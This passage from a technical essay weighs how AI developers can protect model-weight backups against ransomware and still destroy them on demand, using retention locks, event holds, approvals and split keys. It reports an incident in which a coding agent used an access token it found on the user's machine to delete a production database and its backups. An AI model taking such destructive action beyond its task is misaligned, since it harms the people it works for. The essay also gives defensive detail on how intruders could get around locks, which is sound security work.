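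Approvers can also be ill, on a flight or no longer with the company. If nobody can approve, NetApp tells customers to contact its support staff, who can help turn off multi-admin verification without the approvers' consent. An intruder can try to exploit any such exception, for example by calling the support desk. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a criminal group, UNC3944, that called companies' help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for password resets and changes to the second login factor. Voice phishing of this kind was the most common way intruders got into cloud systems in Mandiant's 2025 cases, at 23%. If a developer keeps an emergency way to bypass its approvers, it should be at least as hard to use as the normal approval process.

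Approvals also don't suit frequent, automatic deletions. NetApp advises against using multi-admin verification where much of the work is automated, because each automated task would wait for a person to approve it. A training system that saves a checkpoint and deletes an old one every hour would need 24 approvals a day, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests. The developer could let the training system manage its own working copies and require approvals only for deleting backups.

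### Whether only compliance mode is good enough

Heyer, in *How to ransomware-proof S3 backups with Object Lock*, argues that only compliance mode protects against attackers who fully control the owner's account. Separate accounts, restricted permissions and second login factors all help, but they depend on logins, which attackers specialize in stealing. Heyer thinks governance mode with a poorly guarded bypass permission is worse than no lock, because the owner wrongly feels safe.

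Heyer writes for enum, which sells storage with compliance mode. The argument is still sound for an approval system inside the account it protects, because whoever controls that account can change the approvers or remove the requirement.

Approvals protect backups better when the approvers' logins and the approval rule are in a separate organization, because an intruder who controls the backup account then has to break into a second system or win over someone who uses it. Microsoft says approvals turn an attack that needs one stolen login into one that needs several people to collude. Approvals also protect a vault before anyone locks it. In Microsoft's training exercise about an invented company, an attacker with one stolen backup login weakens the protections, deletes every backup, removes the vault and launches ransomware within 30 minutes. Locked immutability would have stopped the deletions,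 but an intruder who arrives before the owner turns on the lock can block the owner from ever turning it on. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the security settings prevents this.

Heyer also acknowledges that an owner who sets too long a retention period in compliance mode has to pay for the storage until the lock expires. If the locked data were dangerous weights, being unable to delete them could do far more harm than a storage bill. Requiring approvals for deletion is a reasonable alternative for copies that the developer may have to destroy, as long as an intruder with full control of the storage account still can't approve anything.

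### An AI agent that deleted a database

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent in the coding tool Cursor, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

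PocketOS kept its data with the cloud company Railway. The agent found a Railway access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine and used it to send a command deleting the volume that held the database. According to the founder's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), the backups were stored on the same volume, so the command deleted them too.

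Railway already had a waiting period, but it didn't apply to this command. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway offers tokens with narrower access. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). It has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

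A second approver would probably have stopped the agent if Railway had enforced the approval on the API as well as the website, and if the approver had understood the request. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a busy colleague might have assumed it was a test system and approved the deletion. An approval request for a checkpoint should state in plain words which model the checkpoint belongs to and how many other copies exist.

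The 48-hour delay would have been enough even without an approver, because a company notices within minutes when its production database disappears. A deleted backup is easier to miss because nobody uses it day to day. A developer whose agents can reach its backups therefore needs an alarm on deletion requests as well as a delay. The developer should also keep the approvers' logins off any machine where an agent runs, or the agent may find those too.

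### Rolling locks

With a rolling lock, the owner builds in a waiting period by setting a short retention lock and renewing it for as long as the copy is needed. If a program renews a 14-day lock every seven days, an intruder who tries to delete the copy always finds at least seven days left. To destroy the copy, the owner stops the program and waits at most 14 days for the lock to expire, even if the copy has been locked for years.

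If the lock lasts *L* days and the program renews it every *r* days, the time left is between *L* − *r* and *L* days. The owner can therefore rely on only *L* − *r* days of protection, but must plan to wait up to *L* days before deletion. To guarantee 14 days of protection with weekly renewals, the lock has to last 21 days.

If the program crashes or an intruder stops it, the locks expire one after another and every copy becomes deletable within two weeks. Renewing the locks also takes many requests, because S3 locks each file separately. A developer with 90 checkpoints of 1,000 shards each would need nearly 4.7 million requests to renew the locks weekly for a year.

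### Event holds

S3's event holds do the same job without a renewal program, because S3 keeps moving the retain-until date forward until someone releases the hold. Here *r* is zero, so the guaranteed protection and the longest wait both equal *L*. Each of the 90,000 shards needs one request to set the hold and another to release it.

The following example uses compliance mode and a 14-day duration.

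| Date | What happens | Earliest possible deletion |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | The developer uploads a checkpoint with a hold | October 15, 2026 |
| October 1, 2027 | Nothing, and the hold is still on | October 15, 2027 |
| March 1, 2028 | The developer releases the hold | March 15, 2028 |
| March 15, 2028 | The lock expires and the developer deletes the checkpoint | Immediately |

The checkpoint was locked for 531 days, yet the developer waited only 14 days after deciding to destroy it. With an ordinary lock, the developer would have had to guess in 2026 when it would want to delete the checkpoint. If it had chosen two years, it could not have deleted the checkpoint until October 1, 2028, 200 days later than with the lock it used.

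An event hold also helps when someone corrupts the weights. In the earlier example, the 30-day lock on the last clean copy ran out ten days before the developer discovered the corruption. An event hold would have protected that copy until someone released the hold.

Now suppose an intruder releases the hold on March 1, 2028. Even with the root login, the intruder can't move the retain-until date earlier than March 15. If the developer notices on March 6, it can shut the intruder out and place a new hold, and the retain-until date starts moving again from March 20. If the developer notices on March 16, the checkpoint may already be gone.

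A cleverer intruder would cut the duration to one day on March 1 and leave the hold on. AWS says that the retain-until date then stays the same until the current date plus the shorter duration would be later. The date therefore stays at March 15 for 13 days. On March 14 the intruder releases the hold, and the file becomes deletable the next day. The attack still takes 14 days, but an alarm that responds only to released holds would give the developer one day's warning instead of 14. S3 can send notifications for both releases and changes to the duration, and the developer should watch for both. AWS also lets the owner set a minimum duration, which prevents the cut to one day unless the intruder can remove the rule.

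The developer can use the same behaviour to prepare for a possible deletion. When it starts a two-week safety test of a model, it can cut the duration to one day and leave the hold on. By the end of the test, it can delete the checkpoint one day after releasing the hold. If the model passes, the developer raises the duration back to 14 days. During the second week of the test, however, the backup becomes steadily less protected against an intruder.

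Event holds can also involve two people, because releasing a hold and deleting a file are separate steps that the owner can assign to different logins. S3 treats setting and releasing a hold as the same kind of request, so the owner needs a rule that stops the login that can delete files from releasing holds. One person then releases the hold, S3 enforces the 14-day wait, and another person deletes the file. An administrator who can change permissions could take both roles but still couldn't skip the wait. The arrangement requires compliance mode, because in governance mode a single login with the bypass permission could do everything at once.

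AWS suggests going further and giving nobody permission to delete. S3 can then use a rule to remove old versions automatically after their locks expire. The person who releases holds can't edit that rule. A developer ordered to destroy model weights would still have to check that the rule had removed every version.

### How long the lock should last

A lock has to last long enough for the owner to discover an attack and recover from it. It must also be short enough that the owner can destroy the copy in time. If *D* is the time to detect an attack, *R* the time to recover, *L* the length of the lock and *T* the longest acceptable time to destroy the copy, then

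*D* + *R* ≤ *L* ≤ *T*.

A suitable lock exists only if *D* + *R* is no longer than *T*.

The best public figures on *D* come from Mandiant, which reports dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and detection. In its 2025 cases, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was nine days for ransomware and 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false identities. Companies learned of 44% of the ransomware attacks from a ransom demand or the ransomware itself, which means many companies detected nothing until the damage was done.

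The next table is based on Mandiant's distribution of dwell times and the worst case, in which the intruder releases every hold on the first day. The table allows no time for recovery.

| Length of the lock | Ransomware intrusions detected before it ends | All intrusions detected before it ends | Longest wait to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 48% | 42% | 7 days |
| 30 days | 78% | 62% | 30 days |
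| 6 months | 96% | 88% | 6 months |
| 1 year | Nearly 100% | 94% | 1 year |

Extending the lock from one week to one month covers another 30% of ransomware intrusions. Extending it from one month to six covers about another 18%, but the developer may have to wait half a year to destroy a model. Heyer recommends 14 to 30 days for routine backups and considers seven days too short, which fits these figures.

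Companies that hire Mandiant are not a random sample, and an AI developer might detect intruders faster or face more skilful ones. Dwell time also overstates how long an event hold's lock needs to last, because intruders usually spend days exploring before they touch the backups, and the 14 days begin only when they first tamper with a hold. If an alarm goes off at that moment and someone responds, *D* falls from days to minutes. The developer can't fully rely on the alarm, because an intruder with administrator rights may disable it first.

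The 122-day figure has limited bearing on how long a lock should last, because espionage groups mostly want to copy the weights, and a lock doesn't prevent copying. The figure would be more relevant to a group that wanted to sabotage a developer, since it could release the holds and stay hidden until they expired.

Suppose a developer takes nine days to detect an attack and three to recover, so the lock must last at least 12 days. If a regulator gives the developer 45 days to destroy a model, as the Federal Trade Commission gave Rite Aid, any lock from 12 to 45 days works. The 14-day event hold is within that range and leaves a month to find the other copies.

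No lock works if the weights must be gone within six hours because a thief is close to reaching them, since the lock would have to last at least 12 days to protect the backups. A perfect alarm and instant recovery would reduce that minimum to almost nothing, but S3's shortest event hold is one day, four times the six-hour limit. A storage company could offer a six-hour lock, but an intruder who released the holds at midnight could delete every backup at 6 a.m., before most of the staff were awake.

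### Approvals that skip the wait

Requiring several approvals does not guarantee a delay, since three people can agree in ten minutes. A developer could combine approvals with a waiting period, so that one administrator's request takes effect after 14 days and a request approved by three of five people takes effect immediately. Pure Storage's SafeMode is close to this design, because snapshots are normally erased only after a preset delay and two authorized people can change the settings. In S3's compliance mode, approvals cannot shorten the wait.

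An intruder would choose the easier route. One stolen login is enough if the intruder stays unnoticed for 14 days. Three would let the intruder delete everything at once, but on the figures used earlier the chance of having three is 0.86% if the logins are independent. A genuine emergency request has an 84% chance of succeeding within an hour. If too few approvers answer in time, the request stays in the queue, and the 14-day wait has already begun.

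## Choosing the protection for each kind of checkpoint

The right protection for a checkpoint depends on how harmful its loss would be, how harmful its theft would be and how quickly the developer might have to destroy it. For example, an hourly checkpoint from the middle of a run is cheap to replace, while the final weights of a released model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train again.

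### Published advice and practice

RAND describes five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From SL2 upwards, developers keep every copy on a limited number of monitored systems, because a single copy with weaker security can undo the protection on the others. At SL3, each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people can make one.

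RAND's benchmarks for these levels don't cover backing up or deleting weights, but some of the rules would severely restrict backups. At SL4, the data leaving a protected site over all its connections in a year should not exceed a small share of the weights' size, for example 5%. For a trillion-parameter model with 2 TB of weights, a 5% limit would be 100 GB a year, so sending out one 14 TB checkpoint would take 140 years. The developer would have to keep the backup inside the site or carry it by hand to another protected site.

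Even carrying a backup out of the isolated network becomes difficult at SL5, because ordinary media leaving the network may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Here that is 20 GB, and an LTO-9 tape can hold 900 times as much. RAND makes an exception for a sealed device that can run and fine-tune the model but never output the weights, though it knew of no such device in 2024. SL5 also rules out any alternative way to recover a lost key.

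Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4, so a developer that followed Anthropic's recommendation probably couldn't back up such a model to an ordinary cloud bucket, even with a lock.

Government guidance recommends both immutability and deletion. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies, recommends immutable backup storage, especially for logs. The next item recommends irretrievably deleting models or keys after any process that exposes them. The agencies don't explain how to do both with the same file, but they also recommend archiving an encrypted copy of each release in a tamper-proof place and keeping the key somewhere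 else. If the organization can destroy that key, this is the locked copy with a destroyable key described earlier. The guidance is for organizations that run other companies' models, so it doesn't cover training checkpoints. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the ten steps in a follow-up about data, which include secure storage and secure deletion as separate steps.

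Very little is public about how AI developers back up their weights. Anthropic (2026) lists security plans from October 2024, many of them already in place at the time. They include approval by several people for access to weights, temporary permissions and fake weights as bait for intruders. They don't cover the number of backups, their location, any retention locks or the steps for deleting them. A developer has good reasons to keep such details from thieves, so it may have backups that it hasn't disclosed.

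### What it costs to train a model again

A backup of the weights is worth at most the price of retraining, plus the cost of the delay. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs took about 23% of the spending at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

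The $500 million covers several models, so replacing any one of them would have cost less. But the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses estimates up to July 2026. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

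A developer that loses its weights but still has its code, data and research records has to pay for the final training run again, but not for the experiments that led to it. Repeating the run also takes several months of computing power that the developer had probably planned to use for its next model.

### The case for locking no weights

A developer could decide never to put weights under a retention lock, because it knows what retraining would cost but not how much harm a stolen model could do. A released model also has some protection without a backup, because hundreds of inference servers may hold its weights and an attacker would have to wipe them all. And old weights lose value quickly as better models replace them.

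Instead, the developer could lock the code, training data, configuration files and logs. Denain and Wu estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final runs, and the results of that work are mostly in these files. The files also take up less space than a full run's checkpoints. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data was more than 10 TB, which is comparable to a single 14 TB checkpoint and far less than the 1,260 TB from a 90-day run with daily checkpoints.

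Logs are particularly suitable for locking. They contain no weights if the developer sets them up properly, and they may be the only record of what happened after an attack or the destruction of weights. RAND also recommends storing logs of sensitive access where nobody can edit them.

The main objection is the financial cost of an attack. In a hypothetical 90-day training run costing $300 million, each day costs about $3.3 million. A ransomware group that deleted every checkpoint on day 80 would destroy about $267 million of work. The developer would have to start again, which would give it a strong incentive to pay a ransom. A developer may also need to keep old weights for research, as evidence, or because it has promised to preserve its retired models.

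Locking everything except the weights has another drawback. Anyone who has the code, data and configuration can rebuild a model after the developer has destroyed it. The rebuilt model would probably differ in detail but have much the same abilities. A thief would still need enough computing power to train it, which rules out most criminals but not a wealthy state. The developer's own staff would already have that computing power.

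Locking training data can be worse than locking the weights if a regulator objects to the data. The order against Rite Aid, for example, covered the images as well as the models. A developer should therefore encrypt each sensitive dataset under its own destroyable key before locking it. If the developer can identify the data or methods that made a model dangerous, it could also destroy the key to them to prevent the model from being rebuilt.

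### How each design copes with six emergencies

The table assumes that the backup is in a different building from the live copies. The split key has five holders, any three of whom can recover it. Deletion by approval needs three of five people to agree, and their logins are in a separate organization. The event hold is in compliance mode with a 14-day countdown, and the tape is encrypted and stored in an outside vault.

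| Design | Ransomware with full administrator rights | Malicious insider | Theft under way | Order to destroy within 45 days | Fire | Mistaken deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance lock, readable data | Survives | Survives, but the insider may copy it | Can't be destroyed in time | Possible only if the lock ends in time | Survives | Survives |
| Compliance lock, split key | Survives if three shares do | Survives, and is hard to read | Unreadable within hours | Unreadable at once, deleted when the lock ends | Survives if three shares do | Survives unless someone destroys the key |
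| Approvals, no lock | Survives if the approvers' logins are safe | Survives unless three approvers collude | Deleted within an hour if three approvers answer | Possible | Survives | Survives unless the approvers make the same mistake |
| Event hold, readable data | Survives if someone notices within 14 days | As for ransomware, but the insider may copy it | Can't be destroyed in time | Possible after 14 days | Survives | Survives if someone notices within 14 days |
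| Offline tape | Survives | At risk from people with access to the vault | Out of a remote thief's reach | Possible if the developer finds every tape | Survives | Survives unless someone wipes the wrong tape |
| No backup | Lost | Lost | Easy to delete, but the model is lost too | Possible | Lost | Lost |

A good backup can make an emergency deletion faster during a theft. Without one, there is less to delete, but the security chief would have to decide within minutes whether to wipe a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of an alarm that might be false. Most people would hesitate, and the thief would keep copying. If an encrypted tape is safe in a vault, the security chief can wipe every copy on the network and restore the model later. Having the holders lock a split key, as described earlier, gives the security chief a similar option.

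The locked copies survive a fire only because the table assumes they are in another building. If all the key shares were in the building that burned, the encrypted backup would survive but nobody could read it.

The split key is also the best defence against an insider, because one dishonest employee can neither delete nor read the backup. If the locked copy were readable, the lock would prevent the developer from deleting it even after discovering that the employee was passing weights to someone else.

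### Five kinds of checkpoint

The suggestions below apply the designs to an imaginary developer that trains a trillion-parameter model for 90 days at a cost of $300 million. They do not describe any real developer's practice.

| Checkpoint | Cost of losing it | Harm from theft | How fast it may have to go | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, during the run | About $140,000 if the previous one survives | Low at first, rising through the run | Hours | No lock, automatic deletion after a few days |
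| Weekly milestone | About $23 million if the previous one survives | Rising through the run | Hours | Short compliance lock with a split key |
| Released model's final weights | Up to $300 million and an interruption in service | High | Hours in a theft, weeks under an order | Event hold with a split key, and perhaps an encrypted tape |
| Test variant without safety training | A few days' work if the base model survives | Very high | Hours | No backup |
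| Model too dangerous to keep | None, apart from its use as evidence | Highest | At once | No backup, and destruction of every existing copy |

**Hourly checkpoints** mainly protect against crashed machines, and the training system deletes old ones too often for locks or approvals to be practical. If an attacker wipes them all, the developer restarts from the last milestone and loses at most a week of training, worth about $23 million. A developer that wants to risk less can save milestones daily, which cuts the maximum loss to $3.3 million but leaves seven times as many copies to destroy.

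The most valuable milestone checkpoint is usually the base model at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Most of the $300 million has gone into it, and the developer needs it to make every later version. It also has no safety training. Unlike a test variant, it needs a backup, so the developer should use a split key and give this checkpoint its own wrapping key.

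**Released weights.** Safety training gives little protection once a thief has the weights. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic noted that fine-tuning would probably make it easy to bypass or remove a model's safeguards. With some extra work, a thief can therefore make a released model almost as useful as the version without safety training. The developer should protect both equally against theft, but the released model needs the better backup because it earns money and must be restored quickly after an attack.

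**Test variants.** Anthropic also committed in version 2.2 to testing models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, since these could hide what a thief would be able to do with the model. Such a variant takes little compute to recreate from the base model, so the developer can keep one encrypted copy for the tests and delete it afterwards. The developer has to explicitly exclude the variant from automatic backups, because a system that backs up a whole storage area will copy the variant too.

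**A model too dangerous to keep.** By the time the developer learns that a model is this dangerous, its backups already exist, so it is too late to choose their protection. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide on safeguards within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. With daily backups, about 30 more checkpoints could be stored during that month. A developer should therefore treat every checkpoint from a frontier run as one it may have to destroy, and never put a readable one under a compliance lock.

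### An example of expected costs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that ransomware, a fire or a mistake destroys every live copy of a model that would cost $300 million to retrain. A backup fails to restore 5% of the time. There is also a 0.5% chance each year that a theft forces the developer to destroy the model urgently. If a readable locked copy remains, the thief gets it in 20% of those cases. If the copy has a split key instead, the thief can read it in only 5% of the cases where they get it, perhaps by using a data key left on a training machine.

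With *H* as the harm from a theft, the expected yearly costs are:

- No backup: 0.02 × $300 million = $6 million.
- Lock on readable data: 0.02 × 0.05 × $300 million + 0.005 × 0.2 × *H* = $0.3 million + 0.001*H*.
- Lock with a split key: about $0.3 million + 0.00005*H*. The 0.12% chance of losing the key, from the earlier example, adds less than $10,000.

The chance that a thief steals a live copy is the same in all three cases, so the comparison leaves it out. It also leaves out storage costs because they are small next to these sums.

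| Harm from a theft | No backup | Lock on readable data | Lock with a split key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 million | $1.3 million | $0.4 million |
| $100 billion | $6 million | $100 million | $5.3 million |

For the less dangerous model, either kind of backup is much better than none. For the more dangerous one, a lock on readable data is by far the worst choice, and the split key is only slightly better than no backup. The lock on readable data stops being worthwhile when the harm exceeds about $5.7 billion, and the split key when it exceeds about $114 billion.

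The result for the dangerous model depends heavily on how well the developer controls its keys. If the thief could read the encrypted copy in one case in 10 instead of one in 20, the cost of the split-key design would rise to about $10 million, and having no backup would be cheaper. If retraining cost $1 billion, having no backup would cost $20 million a year, and the split key would be the better choice for harms up to about $380 billion.

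Most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, while the developer pays the whole cost of retraining. A developer that counted only its own losses would use a much smaller *H* and might lock readable weights when it shouldn't. It is also hard to put a dollar value on an attack that kills many people, so a difference as small as $5.3 million against $6 million shouldn't decide the choice.

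### Rehearsing a restore and a destruction

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to run exercises for several kinds of incidents, including security incidents involving model weights. It didn't specify whether the exercises would include restoring or deleting weights. The two rehearsals below are suggestions based on the weaknesses described earlier.

To rehearse a restore, the developer picks a milestone checkpoint at random and assumes that the company's main login system is gone. The key holders have to meet or connect without that system, recover the key and load the checkpoint on isolated machines. The team then compares the model's answers with results recorded when the checkpoint was new. It should also resume training for a few hundred steps and check that the error rate follows the original log, because the model may still answer questions normally when the checkpoint's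 optimizer data is damaged.

The team should time every stage. To restore a model by the next morning, for example, they may find they need a connection faster than one gigabit per second. Each rehearsal also creates a readable copy of the weights and puts data keys in the memory of several machines. The team has to wipe these machines afterwards, or the rehearsal will leave behind the kind of forgotten copy that RAND warns about.

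A developer can rehearse destruction on a dummy checkpoint, since it can't rehearse on a model it wants to keep. Some weeks before the rehearsal, a small team creates a file of random numbers with the same size and layout as a real checkpoint. The team sends it through the normal systems, which back it up, copy it to a second site and put it on inference servers and tapes. The team also plants a few copies where a careless researcher might leave them, and keeps a private list of every location.

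The order to destroy the dummy should come without warning, preferably on a Friday evening. The people who would handle a real emergency then have to find the copies, reach the key holders, recall the tapes and record what they did. When they report that they have finished, the first team checks its list and tries to recover the dummy. The developer learns how long the destruction took and which copies survived.

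Even a perfect rehearsal is limited evidence. If the developer plants 30 copies and destroys them all, it can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 9.5% per copy. Four perfect rehearsals a year, with 120 copies in total, lower that bound to about 2.5%. At a 2.5% failure rate, an attempt to destroy 16 real copies would still have a 33% chance of missing at least one. Destroying a key reduces this risk, so the developer should include the key and its backups in the rehearsal.

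The rehearsal must not put real models at risk. An extortionist would want a script that deletes every copy of a model, and a wrong name in the script could turn the rehearsal into a real loss, as in the PocketOS incident. During the rehearsal, the developer should give the script permission to delete only the dummy's files and key, and leave the permissions for real models with the approvers.
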